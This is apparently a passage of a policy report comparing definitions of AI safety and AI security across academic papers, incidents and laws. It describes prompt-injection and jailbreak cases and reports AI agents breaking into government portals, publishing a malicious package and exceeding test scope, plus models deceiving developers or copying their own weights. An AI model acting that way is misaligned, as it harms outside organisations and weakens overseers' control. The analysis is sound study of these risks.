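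The mismatch arises because "safety" can mean a property of a system or a field of work. The glossary defines the property, while the report's title refers to the field. Some disagreements about AI safety and AI security come from the same confusion. For example, a researcher who makes models harder to steal is improving the models' security, but can also call the work AI safety research without contradiction if the aim is to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

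### One hospital, five incidents

These definitions can also be tested against the four combinations of cause and direction that distinguished the reactor from the tram. For AI, the case of an attack that harms the world needs two examples, because the attacker may corrupt the system or use it unaltered.

Suppose the hospital has a general-purpose model that reads X-rays and also writes letters. Applied to five incidents, the definitions give these answers:

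| Incident | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident harms the world:** a flaw in an X-ray image makes the model miss a tumour | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| **Attack harms the system:** a thief copies the model weights | Security | Security | Security |
| **Attack harms the world:** a saboteur corrupts the training data so that the model misses tumours | Security, leading to a safety failure | Both | Both |
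| **Attack harms the world:** a swindler uses the unaltered model to write fake bills to patients | Security by intent, but outside the formal definition | Safety | Safety |
| **Accident harms the system:** a technician leaves the model weights on a public server | Safety by intent, but outside the formal definition | Neither | Security |

The definitions agree on the first two rows. On the third, they differ more in emphasis than in substance, since under all of them the case involves both a security failure and harm to patients. Lin and colleagues treat a similar case, an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and makes it crash, as a security breach that causes a safety failure. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit their own definition of safety, which covers only unintended harm and so would exclude a crash the attacker intended.

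The definitions disagree most clearly about a swindler who has an AI system write his letters. He needs no jailbreak, because a polite request for payment is an ordinary letter. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, defines security as dealing with "adversarial threats and misuse", which covers him. Lin and colleagues also assign intentional misuse to security in their survey of applications, but their formal definition requires an attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations, and he attacks none of these.

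Bengio and colleagues class the fake bills as a safety problem because their definition includes malicious misuse. Qi and colleagues do too, but because the harm falls on people outside the system. For them, security also becomes relevant if the model has guardrails that refuse such requests and the swindler tries to get round them, because he is then attacking part of the system.

Neither label helps the developer decide what to do about the fake bills. Better server security would not help, because the swindler is a customer. A more accurate model would not help either, and might improve his letters. The developer could watch for accounts that send hundreds of similar demands for money, which is closer to a bank's fraud detection than to classic safety engineering or cryptography.

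The definitions don't clearly cover the technician's accidental leak. Qi and colleagues mention only malicious actors when they define the goal of security, so by that definition the leak isn't a security failure. It isn't a safety failure either, because the system has not harmed anyone. But they also say that confidentiality means keeping restricted information from unauthorised people, and putting it on a public server breaches confidentiality even if it was an accident.

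Bengio and colleagues' definition of security mentions leaks without saying they must be deliberate, so the exposed weights fit it. Huang (2024), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security: Navigating the Commonality and Differences*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes accidents more explicitly. He defines AI security by confidentiality, integrity and availability, and his examples include a language model that unintentionally reveals confidential text from its training data. His remedies for lost availability include spare machines and backups, which also help when equipment fails on its own.

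Huang's answer is the most practical for this case. Most IT departments would call an exposed server a security incident before they knew whether anyone had found it. Lin and colleagues' three-part account (asset, vulnerability and adversary) can explain why, although their formal definition can't. The weights are an asset and the technician has created a vulnerability, so only an adversary is missing, and one may appear at any time.

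### The case for strict separation

Lin and colleagues argue that separate terms would help people match remedies to risks. Funders could see how much they spend on accidents and how much on attacks. Regulators could address safety by requiring testing before release, and security by requiring cybersecurity standards and incident response plans.

Another reason, according to Khlaaf, is that the words imply established methods. Security threat modelling, for example, is poorly suited to measuring the hazards that an AI system creates. A list of likely attackers and their routes into a hospital's network would not show how often the hospital's AI model misreads children's X-rays. If a developer uses the terms "safety" or "security" without doing the work those professions expect, customers may be falsely reassured. They might assume, for instance, that specialists had tried to break a "secure"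 chatbot when testers had only checked that its replies were polite.

The best objection to separating safety from security is that engineers often can't separate the work. *For Policy's Sake*, which supports separation, lists this among its likely criticisms. For example, making a car's vision system harder to fool protects the system from attackers and also protects pedestrians from the car. A rigid line could also push people into separate teams that don't talk to each other, and another set of definitions could add to the confusion.

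Zhao replies that connected things can still need separate names, just as doctors distinguish causes, symptoms and treatments although each affects the others. He points to a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security specialists work fairly independently but exchange information at planned points. Lin and colleagues also want to define the two separately but manage them together, and recommend mixed teams and tests for both kinds of failure.

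This answers the worry about teams, but even teams that work well together can't sort a problem by intent when they don't know the intent. Suppose the hospital discovers that thousands of its training scans have the wrong labels. A careless contractor or a saboteur may have mislabelled them. Until investigators find out which, nobody can say whether this is a safety or a security problem under the intent-based definition, and the patients need protection in the meantime. The direction of harm is usually easier to establish. The labels are wrong, so something has damaged the system, and if the model has missed tumours, the system has harmed people.

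### Saying both every time

Qi and colleagues want people who manage AI risks to name safety and security explicitly, even if they use different definitions from the paper's. They fear that researchers campaigning for "AI safety" rules and the officials writing them might think they agree, when the researchers assume the rules will cover attackers and the officials, used to a narrower meaning, cover only accidents.

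As evidence that security gets overlooked, Qi and colleagues searched the technical report on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of the five referred to attacks on AI. A word count is weak evidence by itself, since a company can test for attacks under the heading of safety. But Qi and colleagues add that this and similar reports seldom systematically discussed the models' vulnerability to adversaries.

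*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) covers both terms in one framework. It combines a catalogue of technical threats, made up of 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 more specific variants, with a list of 25 kinds of harmful content. Chang, Saade and colleagues argue that the two belong together because attackers already combine them. An attacker might use a prompt injection to get past a chatbot's content filter and steal training data at the same time. If separate teams watched for offensive output and stolen data, each might see only half of the attack.

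Chang and colleagues use both terms, but their definitions overlap. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. Their definition of AI security adds accountability to the usual protection of systems, which they say requires an AI agent's actions to be transparent and controllable. Transparency appears in both definitions, and control, which many researchers consider central to safety, appears under security.

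People also shorten long names. Chang and colleagues say early on that they will use "AI Security Framework" interchangeably with the full title, and the short form omits "safety". Using both words is least useful if everyone repeats them but works only on the area they already knew.

One argument for using both terms is that they work as a checklist. If two teams both check whether an agent's actions are transparent, the organisation wastes some time, but the harm could be much greater if neither checks for attackers because the project was called "safety". This is a good reason to write both words into a law or a contract, as long as the text also lists the work that each requires.

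### One name for the whole field

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the most developed argument for a single term in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under their definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They were writing mainly about the divide between research on catastrophes and research on social harms such as bias, but their definition also covers intentional harm, so it includes work against AI-enabled terrorism and work on making models resist attackers.

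Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not claim that everyone uses the term this way. They argue that many researchers would agree, if asked, that AI safety is about reducing harm from AI, but in practice treat work on privacy or misinformation as marginal. So they ask which definition would be best. The choice matters because a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, and whom governments invite as experts. A broad boundary would let people judge each project by how much harm it might prevent.

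They quote four existing descriptions of AI safety as close to their own, but these are mixed evidence that the broad definition is already familiar, at least where attackers are concerned. Two of them, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a Washington research centre, cover only unintended behaviour. The other two, from the US AI Safety Institute and Wikipedia, are broader, and Wikipedia's mentions misuse.

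Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also want an inclusive definition, partly for tactical reasons. They think tying AI safety too closely to the survival of humanity could exclude researchers with other motives and give the public a misleading idea of the field. It might also lead people who doubt that AI could wipe out humanity to resist ordinary safety measures.

The main objection to an umbrella term is that it can hide differences that matter in practice. A ministry that funds "AI safety" in the broad sense still has to decide whether to hire statisticians, penetration testers or fraud investigators. Lin and colleagues fear that broad usage makes it harder to match technical methods to risks. Supporters can reply that a broad field may have specialised branches, as medicine does. That reply is convincing for a research community that aims to let people in, but less helpful for a job description or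 budget line, which has to name the branches anyway.

Even the Safety Conception does not include all of AI security. If a company copies a rival's weather-forecasting model and sells the same forecasts more cheaply, the rival has a serious security problem, but preventing the theft would not reduce harm from AI in any ordinary sense. "Security" would also be an awkward term for both fields, because few people would call a misread X-ray a security failure. The NVIDIA framework avoids both problems by using "trustworthiness" to cover safety, security and practices such as testing and auditing.

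*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, lists "trustworthiness" itself as an unclear term. It may refer to robustness, transparency or many other ethical issues. The agenda also lists "AI security", which can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack or studying what advanced AI means for national security. The definitions in the table cover only the first of these two meanings.

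Gekker and colleagues propose a "living glossary" that would record competing definitions, explain who uses each one and change as usage changes. They also suggest testing whether such definitions improve people's understanding. Some disputes, they argue, are misunderstandings that a glossary could clear up, while others reflect real differences in assumptions or goals. They do not recommend choosing one definition yet, because standardising the terms too early could suppress useful debate. The case of the technician's public server looks like a misunderstanding, since a few extra words would close the gap in the definitions. The swindler's case is harder, because people disagree about whether developers should be responsible for what customers do with a working product.

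In the agenda's own chapter on standards, Gekker and colleagues write that AI security standards should protect systems from "both unintentional failures and intentional adversarial attacks". This blurs the distinction between safety and security by counting accidents as a security problem too.

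## Which problems belong to both?

Safety and security overlap most in jailbreaks, misuse without a jailbreak, prompt injection, the theft of model weights, and AI agents that break into computer systems by themselves. These cases differ in whether there is an attacker, who the attacker is, and who gets hurt.

### A jailbreak that produces nothing useful

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse questions about bombs. A user jailbreaks it and gets an answer, but the instructions are too vague to build anything from.

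Qi and colleagues argue that this is a security failure even though no safety failure follows. They treat the guardrail, here the trained refusal, as a critical property of the system, so an attacker who gets past it has damaged the system's integrity, whatever the chatbot then writes. Researchers can therefore study attacks on guardrails as a "self-contained security game", without working out each time how much harm the answer could do. This is normal in security, where a cryptographer who breaks a cipher reports it without first checking whether it protects anything valuable.

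The intent-based definition of Lin and colleagues gives the same result, since the jailbreak is a deliberate attack and the answer harms nobody. Their definition of an adversary also covers people who pursue "unauthorized objectives" without malice, which would include a bored student who wants to make a chatbot swear. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, treat people who provoke a model out of curiosity or for fun as a grey area. Under the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, a chatbot that can only produce useless instructions still counts as safe because it is unlikely to cause harm, but it is unclear whether a cleverly worded question is the "technical interference" that a secure system has to resist.

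The critics who think such jailbreaks hardly matter have a good point that counting successful jailbreaks doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are. If a team reports that 60 of its 100 jailbreaks worked, the results might be 60 rude poems, or 59 rude poems and a working recipe for a poison. Someone who is good at attacking models can produce those answers, but the team also needs a chemist to identify the dangerous one.

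But the criticism is now a weak reason to ignore jailbreaks. By 2026, models were breaking into real companies' computers during tests, so nobody can assume that a jailbroken model will give naive advice, at least about hacking.

### Misuse without a trick

A user asks a model for a program that will break into a company's server, and the model writes it. The user has not attacked the model, so the definitions differ on this case in the same way they differ on the swindler who has a model write fake bills. Lin and colleagues lean towards calling it a security problem, and under the other definitions it is a safety problem.

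This request is recognisably dangerous, unlike a swindler's polite letter, so the developer can train the model to refuse it. Most large developers do this, but Qi and colleagues warn that it works mainly against people who give up after the first refusal. A determined criminal will try a jailbreak next. Qi and colleagues therefore want work both on teaching models what to refuse and on protecting those refusals from attack. They also ask red teams to state which kind of user they are imitating, because early red-teaming of language models seldom included the attacks that security researchers already knew.

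Refusals also hinder people with good reasons to ask. A company testing its own defences needs much the same program as an attacker, and the model usually can't check who owns the server.

A developer could instead try to remove some of the knowledge by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the model's training data. Suppose this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%.

That effect may matter more in a long attack. Suppose an attack needs five tasks in a row, with no second tries, and the score is the chance of completing each one. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing all five falls from 0.9⁵, about 59%, to 0.8⁵, about 33%. A real attacker can usually try again, which makes the difference smaller. Much of the hacking ability would probably remain anyway, because it relies on general programming skill, which the developer wants to keep.

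Removing knowledge suits a model that anyone can download. Its developer cannot monitor accounts or block requests on other people's computers, and users can retrain the model so that it stops refusing. They could also teach it the removed material, but they would have to find that material first. Choosing what to remove takes people who understand cyberattacks, so a measure that counts as safety under Qi and colleagues' definition depends on security expertise.

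A company that runs its own models can also look for misuse as it happens. Anthropic (2026) described cases involving its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 and tried to estimate "uplift", or how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it. It judged that AI adds risk less by producing new exploits than by helping attackers work faster and more widely at every stage of an attack, with fewer resources. If that is right, removing exploit material would still leave attackers with much of that help, because some stages involve ordinary work such as reading documents and writing messages.

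The US government has used a cruder remedy, restricting who may use a model. B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026) reports that the authorities, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. The order also affected Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* dates this to 12 June 2026, three days after their release. A rule based on nationality blocks legitimate foreign users, such as a hospital's IT department, along with foreign spies, and does nothing to stop domestic criminals.

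### Hidden instructions in an email

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise her email, and one message contains an instruction, hidden in white type on a white background, to forward her invoices to an outside address. The assistant receives both her request and the hidden instruction as text, and language models do not reliably tell the two apart. It gives her the summary and also forwards the invoices.

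The definitions mostly agree on this case. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the invoices are the asset, the sender is the adversary, and the vulnerability is the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in the material it reads. Qi and colleagues also treat prompt injection as an attack on integrity, which leads to a safety failure if it harms the user. They mention a 2024 demonstration against Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses, in which injected text made the assistant show a malicious link. Clicking the link sent the user's chat history to the attacker.

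Lin and colleagues suggest that an assistant may be too trusting because its developers gave it the wrong objectives. A flaw in alignment, which they put under safety, can therefore cause the security problem. They also use "prompt injection" for attacks in which a user gets a chatbot to bypass its own filters, which most people would call a jailbreak. The difference matters to the developer, who can close the account of someone who keeps trying jailbreaks. Closing the account of the woman with the invoices would punish the victim and leave the attacker free to write to someone else.

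Safety training helps, but it is a weak defence by itself. If an assistant ignores 99 of every 100 hidden instructions, an attacker who sends 300 differently worded emails has about a 95% chance that at least one will work, assuming the attempts are independent.

Security engineers therefore try to limit what a deceived assistant can do. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads web pages may have all three, because the web addresses it opens can carry information to whoever runs the site. Anthropic's web-reading tool for Claude opens only addresses that the user has typed or that its search tool has returned, to prevent a deceived model from sending out private data in an address it has made up. This restriction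 does not depend on the model noticing that it is under attack. Willison admired the design, but in July 2026 he reported that another researcher had found a flaw in it.

When the tool came out, Willison (2025) described these precautions as Anthropic's approach to "safety", although they protect data from theft. Anthropic had warned customers about "data exfiltration risks" and advised them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive information.

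### Stolen weights

All the definitions class the theft of model weights as a security failure. The theft itself may not hurt anyone outside the company, which still has its own copy and can keep serving its customers. What happens after the theft is harder to classify.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, out of reach of the developer's filters and account checks. The developer cannot correct a fault in the copy or switch it off. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them with further training. If the thief then uses the model to attack a hospital, the safety measures meant to prevent that kind of harm have failed because of a security breach.

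Safety is often a property of a whole service, and the thief takes only part of that service. Anthropic's investigation of break-ins by its own models in 2026 gives some idea of how much the rest of the service can matter. The models were running without the safeguards that normally accompany a public release, and Anthropic later found in tests that Claude Fable 5's filters for cyberattacks would have blocked the three main incidents.

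For this reason, developers may tighten their defences against theft and misuse together. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced security measures to make the weights harder to steal and added limits on using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those limits would do little to stop someone who had the weights.

Preventing theft requires ordinary information security, such as controlling which employees can reach the files. Once the weights are stolen, little can be done. Lin and colleagues list watermarking among the techniques for protecting models, but a watermark can at best help an owner prove that a copy is stolen.

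Some developers publish their models' weights. A criminal who downloads them is as free of the developer's controls as one who steals unpublished weights, but the download is not a security breach. A regulator who treated dangerous models only as a security matter would therefore have rules about stolen weights but not published ones.

### Agents that break in

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in an internal exercise got into a portal run by Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reports that the agent gained unauthorised access to both public and non-public files. It did not reach individuals' medical records.

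This is a safety failure by cause, because a developer's system did something harmful that no person wanted. It is also a safety failure by direction of harm, because the agent harmed someone outside. But the Australian government had an intruder in its files, which any IT department would call a security incident.

Both descriptions are correct, because the agent failed on safety and the portal, a separate system, failed on security. OpenAI's statement covered both, calling the episode "a new kind of cyber incident" and promising to help develop ways of handling such behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

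The portal's owner has to fix the same flaw whether a spy or a research agent got in through it. But intent still affects what investigators look for afterwards, because a spy is more likely than a research agent to have left a way back in or passed the files to someone else.

More such cases came to light that autumn. OpenAI agents had breached a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria, and in October *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reported a further disclosure. OpenAI thought one other Australian incident fell below its disclosure threshold because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access".

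Agents can also cause trouble without breaking in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude's unintended actions into four groups. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In another, it got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Both are security incidents for the owner of the server or data. In a third, Claude got round limits that Anthropic had placed on Claude's web-reading tool.

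The fourth group consists of sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. It is hard to call this a security breach, since the form was there for the public to use. But a false tip can waste detectives' time, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a police reminder that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

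### One company changes its diagnosis

Anthropic considered those actions much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier, which it reclassified within six weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

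Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but it then reasoned that everything was staged.

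In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. That diagnosis attributed the incidents mainly to the open connection. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, and named the alignment problems as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

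The change rested on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model's behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In a test that imitated the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

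A test by the UK institute also makes it hard to blame the internet connection alone. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

For the security company whose login details Claude used, nothing about the incident changed between July and September. The diagnosis still matters because it indicates whether network engineers need to seal the test environment, as for an operational failure, or researchers need to change how the model behaves, as for an alignment failure. Anthropic believes that isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents, but also that Claude should behave properly when other protections fail. It has since added a program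 that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human.

Aviv Nahum, who runs the firm Above Security, put more emphasis on external containment. He told Smalley and Greig that nobody should make a system responsible for containing itself. This is sound advice for a test meant to find out how a model behaves, but it is harder to follow with an assistant that has to use the internet to be useful.

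### The model as adversary

Some researchers treat a model that may be misaligned as an adversary and ask what damage it could do, much as a bank plans for a dishonest employee before it has reason to suspect one. Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage", usually a security term, for a model's own actions that could contribute to a catastrophe, and left out threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central part.

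Misaligned AI is awkward for any distinction based on human intent. Lin and colleagues put it under safety, where they say the "adversary" is usually complexity or uncertainty. But if a model can be an adversary in the ordinary sense, misalignment, the oldest worry in AI safety, is also a security problem. One could keep the definition by counting only human intent, but then "safety" would include a problem for which the most useful methods come from security.

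It may be more practical to ask how the failure happens. An attack differs from an accident, such as a brake wearing out, largely because the attacker searches for weaknesses. An agent can also search for them without intending harm. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, a model that could not reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one of them.

But the comparison with a human attacker has limits. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to hide what they did. The model that scanned the 9,000 targets stopped when it concluded that it had entered a real system, although in most reruns it continued. Security methods are useful for an agent like this because of how it searches, and we can use them without settling whether it has intentions.

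### When the two aims conflict

Work on one kind of problem can make the other worse. In adversarial training, developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Qi and colleagues cite research showing that such training can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a hospital's model misreads every tampered X-ray. Adversarial training would let it read half of them correctly, but would lower its accuracy on ordinary X-rays from 95% to 90%. If the hospital takes 10,000 ordinary X-rays a year, the model would misread 500 more of them. The training would reduce the total number of mistakes only if there were also more than 1,000 tampered X-rays a year, so most hospitals would be better off without it. A security engineer might object that an attacker could target a single patient, such as a head of state, and that the total number of mistakes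 is then the wrong measure.

Labels for AI-generated text raise a similar problem. A hidden watermark can show readers that a machine wrote something, as long as nobody tries to remove it. But for any watermarked text there is an unmarked one with the same meaning, so a determined forger can in principle get rid of the mark. Qi and colleagues complain that policymakers write rules suited to cases where nobody tampers with the watermark and expect them to stop forgers too.

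Safety and security can also conflict in the design of emergency controls. Lin and colleagues point out that a shutdown mechanism needs protection from tampering. If any employee can stop a hospital's AI system, someone can act quickly when it starts giving dangerous advice, but an intruder with one employee's password can also take it out of service. Requiring two managers to approve the shutdown makes it harder for an intruder to trigger, but it also delays the response in a real emergency.

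Openness is a more general source of conflict. Outsiders need details to check whether a developer's account of an incident is right, but attackers may be able to use the same details. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites Claude had misused and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, readers have little besides Anthropic's word that the effects were minimal.

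One compromise is to let a trusted outsider see what the public can't. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to other transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. Openness can also help security. Lin and colleagues note that being able to inspect a model's workings may help an attacker find its weak points, but may also make tampering easier to notice.

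Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities have to choose between realism and containment. A model with live internet access can reach the kinds of systems it would encounter in use, and can damage them. The UK institute used to allow this access as standard in its cyber tests but no longer does. OpenAI now gives agents in its research environments stored copies of web pages. But a sealed test may not show how a model would behave outside it. When Anthropic ran its newer models through the simulation of the PyPI incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about how far the results would apply to the real world.

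## How do laws, standards and companies use the two words?

Laws and standards on AI often use both "safety" and "security" but seldom define them. Of three influential texts, only an American framework from 2023 explains what makes a system "safe" or "secure". A European code of practice from 2025 has a chapter called "Safety and Security" that defines neither word. A California law from 2025 counts some thefts of model weights as "safety incidents".

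### Two entries on an American list

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's standards agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its list of the properties of a trustworthy system has separate entries for "safe" and "secure and resilient".

On this account, a system is safe if under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. It is secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. The "security" entry also includes resilience, the ability to withstand unexpected trouble, whether or not an attacker causes it. A hospital model that keeps working through a power cut is resilient, for example, so the entry covers some accidents as well as attacks.

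Qi and colleagues point out that NIST refers readers to different professions for safety and security. It recommends learning from fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and using its own Cybersecurity Framework for security. This helps the people who investigate a hospital's clinical errors and the people who run its network see which part is theirs, but it does not make clear who should handle a jailbreak.

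NIST is revising the 2023 version of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the agency's web page about the guide. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those instructions affects the distinction between "safe" and "secure". In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a companion guide to "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure, again using a third word to cover both safety and security.

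### The European code divides the work

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely through society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for these companies to show that they meet those duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

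The glossary of the "Safety and Security" chapter defines dozens of terms, such as "appropriate" and "including", but not "safety" or "security". It defines "safety mitigations" only by reference to Commitment 5 and "security mitigations" only by reference to Commitment 6, so readers have to infer the difference from what each commitment requires.

Commitment 5 mostly concerns what a model will do and for whom. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access first. These measures have to withstand jailbreaks and users who retrain the model to remove its refusals.

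Commitment 6 requires cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it, to prevent theft and unauthorised release or access. The measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy, and restricting entry to data centres.

Both halves of the code therefore deal with attackers, so it does not follow the classic distinction between accident and attack. Qi and colleagues call a successful jailbreak a security failure, but a company that follows the code would treat it as a failed safety mitigation. The division is closer to how a company organises its staff, with one group responsible for the model's behaviour and another for the computers.

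The security half describes attackers in much more detail than the safety half. A company has to name the attackers it intends to withstand, and the list must include an outside group with no government behind it. The glossary describes this group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have the infrastructure for major cyberattacks but no access to the company. The safety half has no comparable description of a jailbreaker, and comes closest with a rule that testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

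Companies must also guard against "insider threats", which the glossary defines to include spies, disgruntled employees, "accidental model leakage" and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of storage. Under the code, a misaligned model's attempt to escape is therefore a security matter, and so is the case of the technician who left the hospital's model on a public server, which some academic definitions left unclassified.

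Training data appears under both safety and security. Removing examples that might teach the model unwanted behavior is a safety mitigation, while checking for signs of tampering is a security mitigation. A careless contractor and a saboteur can leave the same wrong labels, so it would make sense for one team to do both.

The division affects what a company must do. A company need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one already available for download. Guarding it would achieve little, because a thief could download the better model for free. The security commitment also ends when a company publishes a model's weights. The safety commitment has no such exemption, so the company must still consider what people might do with the model.

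The chapter also uses both words in other senses. Following the AI Act, it lists risks to "safety" and to "public security" among the kinds of systemic risk. "Public security" concerns the protection of society, whereas a "security mitigation" protects a model from theft. To avoid one such clash, the drafters wrote "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling", which already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

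### When a burglary becomes a safety incident

California's law covers some of the same ground but has a different rule for theft. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

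- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model does certain things, such as helping to make a biological weapon.
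- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A security breach can therefore be a safety incident in Californian law, but usually only after someone has been hurt. Suppose a developer discovers on 2 March that a gang has copied its model's weights. The EU code would require it to report the theft by 7 March, but SB 53 would not require a report yet. In May the gang uses the model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer learns on 20 May that its model was used, and has until 4 June to report to California.

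SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline, which applies when a developer discovers that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline may not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because under a literal reading of the law such a theft is not a critical safety incident, even if the thief is dangerous.

When no one has been harmed, the law may require a developer to report a model that deceives the developer, but not the theft of a whole model.

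The table compares the reporting deadlines for four events. Each deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it.

| Event | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A gang steals the weights but hurts nobody | Five days | No report |
| The gang uses the stolen model in an attack that kills a patient | Five days for the theft, ten for the death | 15 days |
| A developer's agent breaks into a government portal but hurts nobody | Five days, if the breach is serious | No report, unless the agent also deceived its developer as described above |
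| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring but does no other harm | No specific deadline | 15 days, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

The third row resembles the June 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. The EU code puts cyberattacks and stolen weights in the same reporting category. It also uses one definition for weights taken by a thief and weights that a model copies out itself, so the developer does not have to establish who did it before reporting.

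California's injury condition excludes trivial cases, which is reasonable, but the legislature could have excluded them without waiting for an injury, for example by requiring reports only when the weights leave the developer's control. Without any such limit, "unauthorised access" to weights could include an employee who opens a file without permission, and a state office that received a report of every such lapse might miss the serious ones.

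SB 53 does cover the prevention of theft. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not set a level of protection, but developers must follow what they publish. Smaller companies that train frontier models must report incidents but do not have to publish a framework.

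Earlier Californian proposals used "security" more prominently. SB 1047, an unsuccessful 2024 bill, would have required a "safety and security protocol", according to the California Legislature's summary. The California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 still used that phrase. By the time SB 53 became law, the document was called a "frontier AI framework", but the law kept the duty to describe cybersecurity.

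### Other states follow

New York's rules on stolen weights were stricter at first. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally gave developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, this included certain events that increased the risk of critical harm, such as the unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights, so a theft could count even if the thief had not yet used the model.

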